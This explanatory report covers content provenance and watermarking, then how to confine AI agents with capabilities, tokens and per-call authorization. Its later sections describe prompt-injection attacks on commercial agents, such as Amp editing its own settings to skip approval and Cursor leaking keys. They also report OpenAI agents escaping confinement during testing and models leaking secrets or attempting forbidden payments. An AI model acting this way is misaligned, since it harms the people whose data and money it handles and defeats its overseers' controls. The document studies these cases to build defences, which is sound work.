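A thief might attach a photo of a letter from the supplier's bank confirming the new account, so that the clerk's phone calls seem unnecessary. An image generator can make a convincing one in seconds. The firm could ask for the photo's provenance, a checkable record of where the file came from and how it has changed since, instead of studying the picture.

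The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose more than 300 members include camera makers, news organizations and AI companies. It calls the records Content Credentials, and C2PA (2025) explains how they work.

### Inside a Content Credential

Suppose a photographer uses a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes a set of statements called assertions. Two are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to the file, in the simplest case with a hash of the file's data.
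2. The camera combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which normally travels inside the image file.
3. The camera includes the certificate that a certification authority issued for its key.
4. If the camera is online, it can add a signed timestamp from an independent service, which proves that the photo and its manifest existed by then. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.
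5. When somebody edits the photo in software that supports the standard, the software checks the old manifest, writes a new one and lists the original as an "ingredient". A collage has an ingredient for each picture in it, and an AI-generated image can list the prompt as one.

Software that displays the photo can then check the record:

- It recomputes the hash. If anybody has changed the picture since the last signature, the hash won't match.
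- It tests the signature with the public key in the certificate.
- It looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list.
- It checks that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and that the issuer had not revoked it.

The trust list matters because anyone can generate a key pair and write a certificate for it in a camera maker's name. To join the list, a certificate authority must follow C2PA's certificate policy. For C2PA to recognize their cameras or software as conforming, manufacturers must show that the products meet its security requirements, including protection of the signing key.

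If all these checks pass, the viewer knows which device or program signed the file and that the file is intact. C2PA says that Content Credentials don't verify whether the recorded information is true. The thief could print a forged bank letter and photograph it with an approved camera, and the photo would pass because the camera did photograph a sheet of paper. A photo of a screen or of a staged accident would also pass.

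A missing credential proves even less. Most existing photos have none, many programs delete credentials when they save a file, and a forger can delete them deliberately.

### The Nikon certificates

Signing can also go wrong inside the camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photos. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one. The camera would accept a picture without credentials from another camera, blend it in and sign the result.

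Horshack then got the camera to sign an image he had generated with AI, which showed a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the image to Nikon's raw file format and fed it to the camera through the same mode, and the camera signed an exact copy.

Horshack got the camera to sign a false claim without stealing a key, so the hash matched and the certificate was genuine. Someone with a leaked key could do more damage, because they could sign any number of files without a camera.

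Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, which also made the credentials on honest customers' photos worthless as proof. The pug image still passed, because the available checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, the image failed. A camera that never reconnected to Nikon's cloud service could also keep signing photos.

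Once a key or device has signed falsely, the only remedy is to revoke its certificate. Viewing software that doesn't check for revocation therefore breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access. A newsroom that relies on credentials should find out whether its software makes this check.

### Labels from AI tools, and watermarks

An AI company can use the same standard to label its output. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produces a supported image file, it attaches a signed credential recording that Claude made or processed the file. This credential is evidence of AI involvement, unlike a camera's, which is evidence that a camera took the picture. Neither kind of credential carries over to a screenshot.

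A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In an image, it consists of small pixel changes that people don't notice but software can find. It may mark the picture as AI-generated or contain an identifier that software can use to look up a stored copy of a lost manifest. C2PA also allows lookup by fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture. A fingerprint search returns near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

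A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead.

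Suppose, as a simplification, that the model is choosing between two equally good words. The key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each, and the model picks the word with the higher number. It still picks each word half the time, so a reader notices nothing. But anyone with the key can recompute the numbers. The chosen words' numbers average about 0.5 in ordinary text but about 0.67 in watermarked text, because the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3.

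Over 200 such choices, chance alone would rarely move the average more than 0.04 away from 0.5, so 0.67 clearly indicates a watermark. But if only 20 of the 200 words involved a free choice, the average would be about 0.52, which chance could easily produce. This is why watermarks work badly on short passages, computer code and factual statements, where often only one word is right.

In OpenAI's tests, reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. OpenAI set the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of unmarked text. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

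A text watermark is also weak evidence of who had the ideas. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, since Claude chose every word, while light proofreading may leave no detectable trace. The firm couldn't use a watermark, or any other sign of AI writing, to determine whether the supplier's email is genuine.

| Mark | What finding it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
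| Credential signed by a camera | That camera signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | The scene may be staged, or the camera may have a flaw |
| Credential signed by an AI tool | The tool made or processed the file | Saving the file again may delete it |
| Watermark in pixels | A particular company's generator was probably involved | A forger can use a generator that adds none |
| Watermark in word choice | A particular company's model probably chose many of the words | Short or reworded text may not show it |

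### Marking duties in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Slaughter and May notes that separate rules require organizations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text.

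A voluntary code of practice has about 190 signatories. CEPIC, a picture industry association, says the code suggests that AI companies use both signed metadata and invisible watermarks. The press standards body IPTC notes that signatories also promise not to deliberately remove marks from material their systems process.

The duty to make text detectable excludes very short text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a threshold of 200 tokens, so an ordinary email asking for a change of bank details would probably fall below it.

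California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the research centre CREATe calls it "very similar". One important difference is that the version legislators passed in 2024 covers images, video and audio but not text.

The large AI companies have adopted text watermarks to different extents:

- **Anthropic** applies them worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support in models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although six older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.
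- **OpenAI** announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on, but it is off by default.
- **Google** already watermarks most of its AI-generated text with its SynthID system, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society.

The firm's clerk probably couldn't check an email for the first two watermarks. Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected organizations such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, and OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI employee who proposed an early text watermarking method in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection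 tools.

There is a reasonable argument for restricting access to watermark detectors. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms, and a teacher who didn't understand these might accuse an innocent student. Anyone with unlimited access could also reword a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. But CREATe reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, so restricting access may not protect it for long.

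Both companies do let anyone check image files for their signed credentials.

### Whether the marks reach anyone

Most people would learn that a picture has a mark only if the platform where they see it reads the mark and displays a label. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the credentials, and only YouTube displayed any sign that the video was AI-generated, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

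Larger tests had better but still poor results. In October 2025, the publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos:

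| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Both audits predate the legal duty to mark AI output, so more of it may be marked now. But Article 50(2) applies to the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't directly require social networks to show the marks.

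Part of the problem is that different tools store the information in different parts of a file. IPTC found that Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI tool but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they didn't read the part of the file where Meta had written the label. The information may also be lost before a file is uploaded. Indicator found that just saving an AI-generated video on a laptop first removed the metadata that many services rely on.

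These uploads tested ordinary use, in which nobody tries hard to hide anything. A determined forger would do better.

A label also has to affect the person who sees it. In the warning-label experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, most people still didn't recognize the AI-generated videos. Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher whom Uuk quotes, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. Neither result measures whether people believed what the material claimed. Someone may scroll past a labelled video of a politician taking a bribe and still think less of the politician.

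### Marking the fake or certifying the genuine

The EU legally requires AI output to be marked, while camera makers such as Nikon offer to certify genuine recordings. C2PA's standard supports both approaches, but which one people rely on matters in practice.

The case for marking AI output is that a small number of companies generate much of it and can add marks automatically. The public doesn't have to buy anything, and labels would reveal many fakes that people pass on without meaning to deceive. The main objection is that serious forgers will choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. Successful labelling could even help them, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI pictures may trust a picture without one.

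Certifying genuine recordings avoids this weakness. A forger gains nothing by leaving the credential off, and needs an approved device, a stolen key or a flaw like Nikon's to add one. But it puts the work and the risk on people who have done nothing wrong.

A credential can put a photographer's privacy at risk even if it doesn't name them. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the standard for naming people, puts the name in a separate statement from the device's signature. But Nikon's customers must register with its cloud service before they can sign, and a company that knows which account received which certificate may be able to trace a photo to the account holder. Someone who films police violence might reasonably decide not to sign the footage for that reason.

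If the manifest for a photo's credential is stored on the web, looking it up may also reveal to the site's operator who is examining the photo. C2PA therefore recommends that viewers look first for a copy stored beside the file.

The other drawback affects people without approved devices. Nikon listed only the Z6III as compatible at launch and warns that the service may not be available in some countries. Many important recordings come from bystanders using whatever phone they have. If editors began to distrust unsigned pictures, these witnesses would be the first to lose credibility.

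It seems best to count a valid credential in a recording's favour without counting a missing one against it. A newspaper can require signed photos from its own staff, because it can give them cameras that sign photos. When a stranger sends an unsigned photo, an editor can call the stranger, look for other witnesses and compare the photo with other pictures of the place.

### When somebody calls a genuine recording fake

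Better fakes also make it easier to deny real events. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) gives the example of Donald Trump, who falsely claimed in 2024 that photos of the large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Nobody has to make a fake for such a denial to work, because the public only has to know that such photos could be AI-generated.

Signed photos from several news agencies would be good evidence against that claim, and so would testimony from thousands of people who were there. A detector is less useful, because a person who rejects the photo can reject the detector's result too.

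Marks that identify AI output can accidentally help someone deny a true account. Suppose a witness writes an account of an assault in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. The translation will carry a watermark, and a lawyer for the accused could truthfully say that an AI system produced it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this as one of the technology's two major limitations. The witness's best protection is to keep the Polish original.

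### Evidence in court

Courts have to decide disputes even when nobody can tell a real recording from a fake. In the George Washington Law Review, Diamantis and colleagues ask what would happen if courts faced "deepest fakes", which would cost nothing to make and be indistinguishable from real recordings. They criticize earlier proposals, such as relying on experts to spot deepfakes, for assuming that every fake has some flaw.

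Diamantis and colleagues expect courts to handle fake recordings with at most small changes in procedure, because courts already deal with other evidence that is easy to falsify. Anyone can lie in the witness box, and lies have no visible flaw either. Courts let each side challenge the other's evidence and give jurors the context they need to judge it, and the same process should work for recordings.

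Suppose the firm refuses to pay the 48,000 euros because it says the goods never arrived, and the supplier produces a security video of its driver unloading them. Several kinds of evidence could support the video:

- The driver can testify that she made the delivery and that the video shows what happened. The firm's lawyer can then question her.
- The person who runs the camera system can explain how it records, who copied the file and who has kept it since. This history is known as the chain of custody. If somebody recorded the file's hash when copying it, the court can confirm that nobody has changed it after that point.
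- The warehouse's gate log and the driver's phone records can show whether the truck was there, and the supplier doesn't control either of them.

None of this requires examining the video for flaws. The hash can't show that the file was genuine when somebody copied it, and the driver may be lying. But a forger would need her to risk a perjury charge and would have to falsify records that other people keep.

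Witness testimony isn't strictly a safeguard that works without judging content, because jurors still have to judge the witness, and a persuasive liar may fool them. It is useful because witnesses have to answer questions, and their answers can conflict with other evidence.

This is probably a good answer for a trial over a large sum, but it is far too expensive for a customer who wants a refund for a rotten melon. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef study such everyday disputes in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026). The seller or insurer often has only a photo and a short explanation. They showed 136 people real and AI-generated photos of things like damaged cars and spoiled food, and the participants did no better than chance with the two best image generators. Four AI models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from one of those generators.

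Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records. People and the AI models made largely unrelated errors, so each could catch some fakes that the other missed. The four AI models tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so adding more models would help less.

Sellers and insurers can also rely less on photos. A shop can ask the customer to return a broken lamp before giving a refund, and an insurer can send someone to look at a damaged car. For a melon, it may be cheapest to give the refund and limit how many such refunds each account can claim in a year.

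## Limiting an AI agent to the authority its task needs

A yearly limit on melon refunds caps what the shop can lose, even if every photo it receives is fake. A firm's AI purchasing agent reads emails from strangers, and sooner or later one of them may fool it. The firm should similarly restrict the agent's permissions so that it can do little harm if that happens.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

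*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the company had given it permission to write to files there.

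The company kept its billing records in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no permission to change those records, but the compiler did. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

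Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

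The underlying problem is ambient authority, permission that a program can use for any request because it comes with the program's identity. Most programs still run with ambient authority. A word processor, for example, can usually delete any file that its user can, whether or not the user wants it to. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security software company Semgrep, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble.

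AI agents often collect ambient authority from several places. Semgrep points out that an agent connected to email, a database and a command line can use all three no matter what prompted it, so text hidden in an email can make it run a command. Tymshare's customer had to know a file name, whereas an agent takes requests in ordinary language. Meta's support assistant, which relinked Instagram accounts for strangers, was a confused deputy of this kind.

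### Permission that comes with the object

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A car key works in roughly the same way. Handing it to a valet tells him which car to fetch and lets him drive that car but no other.

The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and customers would give it a capability for their debugging notes. Customers couldn't pass it a capability for the billing file because they wouldn't have one. The compiler would no longer need to inspect file names.

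The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea of capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), deals with separately written programs that are supposed to cooperate but may damage each other's work. In the object-capability approach that Miller developed, a program's reference to an object is itself the capability. A program can start with a reference, get one by creating the object, or receive one from another program that has it, but it can't get one by guessing a name.

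The holder of a capability can delegate it by giving it to someone else. The holder can also weaken it first, which is called attenuation. For example, a program that can read and write a whole disk can create a wrapper that can only read one folder, and pass on the wrapper.

Revoking a capability looks harder than granting one, since the recipient already has the reference. The usual solution is to give the recipient an intermediary that forwards each request to the real object, and to keep a switch that turns the intermediary off. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro respond to earlier work that had supposedly proved revocation impossible in capability systems. They argue that such analyses considered only how access rights can move between programs and left out what an intermediary program can do.

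### Adding restrictions to a token

The operating system or programming language prevents forgery of capabilities inside one computer, but cryptography has to do this between companies. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it.

The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose a payment service has a secret key K and wants to issue a token with the identifier "token 81". It computes:

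c₀ = HMAC(K, "token 81")

The firm receives the identifier and c₀, which together allow any payment from its account. Before giving the token to its agent, the firm adds two restrictions, called caveats, each time using the last code as the new key:

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "payee is supplier 4471")

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "amount is at most 50,000 euros")

The agent receives the identifier, both caveats and c₂, but not c₀ or c₁. It can add a third caveat in the same way. It can't remove a caveat, because that would require an earlier code, which it can't compute from c₂. When the agent requests a payment, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with c₂. If they match, it checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

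A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a supervisor is logged in. The main drawback is that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because only it has K. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. Birgisson and colleagues suggest making such tokens so easy to issue that each can last only seconds.

### Paying the supplier with two kinds of permission

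Suppose the supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros is due, and a forged email has fooled the agent. The agent might hold a general payment token, or it might hold a permission to pay supplier 4471 up to 50,000 euros, once, by Friday, to the account on file.

| What the agent tries to do | With the general token | With the narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the "new" account given in the forged email | The thief gets 48,000 euros | The payment service refuses, because the account isn't the one on file |
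| Pay an invented company, as text hidden in an attachment instructs | The thief gets the money | The service refuses, because the payee isn't supplier 4471 |
| Pay the supplier 480,000 euros because of an extra zero | The firm overpays by 432,000 euros | The service refuses, because the amount is over the limit |
| Pay the same invoice twice | The firm pays twice | The service refuses the second payment |
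| Pay a false invoice for 48,000 euros from the genuine supplier | The supplier gets the money | The supplier gets the money |

The last row is the important exception, because the payee, account, amount and date are all correct even if the supplier bills for goods it never delivered. The firm can reduce this risk by having ordinary code issue the permission only after the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. It could then set the limit at exactly 48,000 euros, which would also prevent a small overpayment.

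Two parts of the permission depend on records kept elsewhere. "Once" works only if the payment service records each permission it accepts, since a macaroon is just data and the agent could present it again. "The account on file" protects the payment only if the file is correct. If a thief has already persuaded a clerk to change the supplier's record, a payment made under the narrow permission will go to the thief.

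### What common agent frameworks check

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software package that passes the model's requests to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a request, such as the account receiving a payment, are authorized. Developers can add this check, called per-call authorization.

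Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", but a tool is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because an agent with a refund tool can try to refund anyone.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and gave it a fixed request to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out. The same request failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. ScopeGate applies these rules before a tool runs:

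1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the receiving account, must be on a list of approved ones.
3. An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the operator requires it, the request must have an identifier that prevents the same action from happening twice.
5. If any check fails or causes an error, ScopeGate refuses the request.

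No model output may influence the lists, even indirectly. Otherwise, the text that corrupts the agent's request could also add the thief's account to the approved ones.

The test with the fixed request shows how the software handles a bad request. To show how often models make one, Mellafe Zuvic cites a separate set of trials on 27 models, in which injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The trials were simulated, and no real money moved.

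ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an AI attacker that could see why each earlier request had failed. It allowed all 10 legitimate requests. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the checker and the tests, so other attackers may find something he missed. The tests did expose a mistake in an earlier version, which let through a request to pay "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results. That version checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, and any such comparison with "not a number" comes out false.

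### Languages and runtimes that track capabilities

A separate checker can check only the requests that reach it. Another approach is to run the agent in an environment where it can't express a forbidden action.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write short programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. Each piece of code has a type that records which capabilities it can use. Before a program runs, the compiler checks these types and rejects any code that would use an undeclared capability or keep one after it has expired.

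Suppose an agent has to summarize a secret contract. It receives the contract in a sealed container that accepts only code with no capabilities. The compiler accepts code that just shortens the text, and the summary stays sealed. If the code also sends the text over the network, the compiler rejects it before it can run. The agent can have a separate, trusted model read the contract, but the agent never sees that model's answer in plain text.

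Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 trials each, some with injected instructions and some in which the user directly asked for secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the sealed containers, but without them Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the restrictions, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service tasks than with ordinary tool calls, and one model did slightly worse on a set of programming problems.

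The guarantee covers only what happens within the language. If the agent may start an outside program, the compiler can't check what that program does. An agent could also leak a little information through timing, for example by taking longer when a secret contains a certain word.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts the checks in the runtime, the software that the agent runs on. It is meant for agents that write new tools for themselves, install add-ons and start helper agents. None of these steps gives the agent new authority over existing files or services. Each capability specifies a resource and the permitted operations, and may have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. A helper can receive no more authority than its parent has. Restoring a saved copy of an agent doesn't restore permissions revoked since the copy was made.

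In Zhang's main evaluation of 33 tasks, the runtime allowed no unauthorized effects and made no wrongful refusals (0 out of 119 for each). That is good evidence that the code follows its rules on those tasks. Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime isolates an agent as strongly as an operating system kernel can, or that it can undo an action such as a payment.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses eleven attacks to argue that limits like these should sit outside the model. Security researchers had demonstrated the attacks on commercial products, and the ping attack on Claude Code is one of them. These are five others:

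| Product | What the attacker's text made it do | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Amp, a coding agent | Edit its own settings so that the attacker's commands no longer needed approval | Prevent the agent from changing those settings |
| Devin, a coding agent | Use a testing tool to put its whole file system on the public internet | Limit the tool to preset network ports |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leak passwords and keys after reading a malicious support ticket | Limit it to the folders it is working on |
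| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in to the attacker's page | Isolate it or control where data can go |
| A computer-using agent | Copy a command from a web page and run it | Ask the user before text moves from the browser to the command line |

All eleven attacks moved information somewhere it shouldn't have gone. The paper's summary also identifies excess permission in six of them, and its discussion mentions excess permission in a seventh, which targeted ChatGPT's memory feature.

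The paper analyses what would have prevented each attack. It doesn't report building the defences and repeating the attacks against them, so it doesn't show what percentage of attacks would fail. The sample is also narrow, since one researcher, J. Rehberger, published ten of the eleven attacks.

The argument is strongest for Amp, because an agent has no good reason to approve its own commands, and locking one file would have prevented it from doing so. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT Operator, because people use a browsing agent to visit unfamiliar pages, and the paper concedes that isolating such an agent without making it useless is an open problem.

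### Would a better model be enough?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should not rely on model robustness alone, because ordinary language is too ambiguous to settle what an agent may do, and a small change in an input can still make a model misbehave. Some people favor making models robust instead of surrounding them with rules, and the paper accepts that better models greatly reduce successful attacks and that outside controls take work and can get in the way.

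The figures above partly support both sides. One flagship model never attempted the forbidden action in the trials that Mellafe Zuvic cites, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injection trials without the sealed containers. A model like that is probably good enough for sorting newsletters. But the same Claude model revealed secrets in 2 of the 6 trials in which the user asked for them under a pretext, and a firm may switch to a cheaper model next month. A check on the receiving account works the same way with any model and adds little delay. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar checker took one or two millionths of a second per decision.

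### Would a capable model break out anyway?

The opposite objection is that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their confinement during internal testing and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows a failure to apply security principles throughout the system, not that confinement can't work. It adds that people can read, analyse and tighten an explicit policy. As long as enforcement stays correct, tightening a policy never permits something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

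This reply is only partly convincing. After any escape, somebody can identify a principle that the builders broke, but that doesn't show that builders can get everything right before a very capable agent starts looking for mistakes. The paper admits that this is difficult, especially when confinement depends on large, general-purpose services.

Narrow permissions still help if an agent escapes its isolation. If the purchasing agent's computer holds a general payment token, an escaped agent can empty the account. With only the permission for supplier 4471, it must also break into the payment service or deceive an employee with more authority. Deceiving an employee may be easier, which is one reason to keep the telephone checks for changes of bank details.

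### Turning a loose request into a narrow permission

The hardest step comes before any of this enforcement, when a person or program has to turn a manager's instruction, such as "pay the usual bills this week", into a list of suppliers, accounts, amounts and dates.

Ideally, the rules would permit exactly the actions that the request authorizes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can simply check this, because the request is ambiguous and leaves words such as "usual" or "sensitive" undefined. Any program that compares the request with the rules must interpret the language, so it will sometimes be wrong.

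Mistakes in setting permissions can let attacks succeed even when enforcement works perfectly. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks against their checker, which gives each helper agent a subset of its parent's permissions and cancels them all when somebody revokes the parent's. With correct permissions, it stopped all 45. When they added one outside web address to the permissions as a "convenience", 30 attacks succeeded, although the checker worked exactly as before.

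Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can derive permissions from a task description. The study used 600 descriptions of office tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15, and kept 100 for the final test. A small language model trained for the purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the tests and left out at least one necessary permission in 21%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 42% and 11%.

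Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system must leave out a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90 (precision is roughly the share of granted permissions that the task needs). Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Even so, choosing permissions for each task was much safer than giving an agent everything its department might need. Department limits alone removed 28% of the unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk, and adding the small model raised this to 84%. The 84% somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts permissions that the model wrongly withheld.

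The method also trusts the task description. If a forged email can change the description, the software may grant exactly what the forger wants.

Asking users to write the rules themselves can give less protection than asking them to approve each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve each action individually.

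Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133. This result comes from rules about four very broad categories, and users might have found it easier to commit to a specific rule such as "never pay an account that isn't on file".

Software can also learn to predict what a user would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy on its model's high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% for users with no history. But predicting approval is a doubtful goal if people approve things the task doesn't need, as Yan's participants did.

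An agent also does not always notice that it lacks permission. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models were right 99.7% of the time when a written policy told them to ask first. In a smaller set of cases without such a clear rule, they were right about 90% of the time when they had permission to act, and between 65% and 80% of the time when they didn't, depending on how strict the scoring was.

For the purchasing agent, the firm can avoid most of this interpretation. A purchase order lists the supplier and the price, and code can copy them into a permission without reading the manager's message or the supplier's email. The manager then only has to confirm anything new, such as a first payment to a supplier. This works for routine tasks that leave structured records. A request like "sort out my trip to Lisbon" has no purchase order, so someone will have to accept either a broader permission or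 more questions.

Permissions that appear only when a task needs them and disappear afterwards also fit poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes this problem and lists such permissions as an open research question.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

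Suppose the firm lets its agent pay suppliers, but only to the account on file, and also lets it update supplier records. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent pay any account. A forged email can get the agent to replace a supplier's account details with the attacker's and then send the payment there.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a capability-composition attack. The proposed operating system would give an agent only the functions it declared before starting a task, and would examine combinations of functions as well as single requests.

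An agent can also get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If payments above 10,000 euros need a second approver, an agent could send 48,000 euros without one by making five payments of 9,600. The payment service needs to keep a running total for each supplier, and for all the firm's agents together if there are several.

Some combinations of permissions are dangerous enough to ban outright. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect confidential emails and send them out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack, but an email assistant needs some of each, so a firm may have to settle for partial limits such as a list of approved recipients.

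In Noyan's tests, general bans on combinations of permissions added no measurable benefit while the small model was choosing the permissions. Without that model, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules need finer permissions and should apply while the agent is working, when the software can check what the agent has done.

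*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a plan and blocks any tool that isn't in the plan or is called before its turn. For example, it could block a payment until the invoice had matched the order. The system also tries to predict what a step would make possible, but this part never stopped a malicious action in the evaluation.

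An agent that takes only permitted actions can still leak a secret through the content of a message. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any checker that ignores a message's content and length. If the checker lets an agent post a harmless comment where outsiders can read it, it must also let the agent post one containing a secret, because it cannot distinguish them. In their trials with complete workflows, all the remaining leaks came through public comments on code. A filter that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

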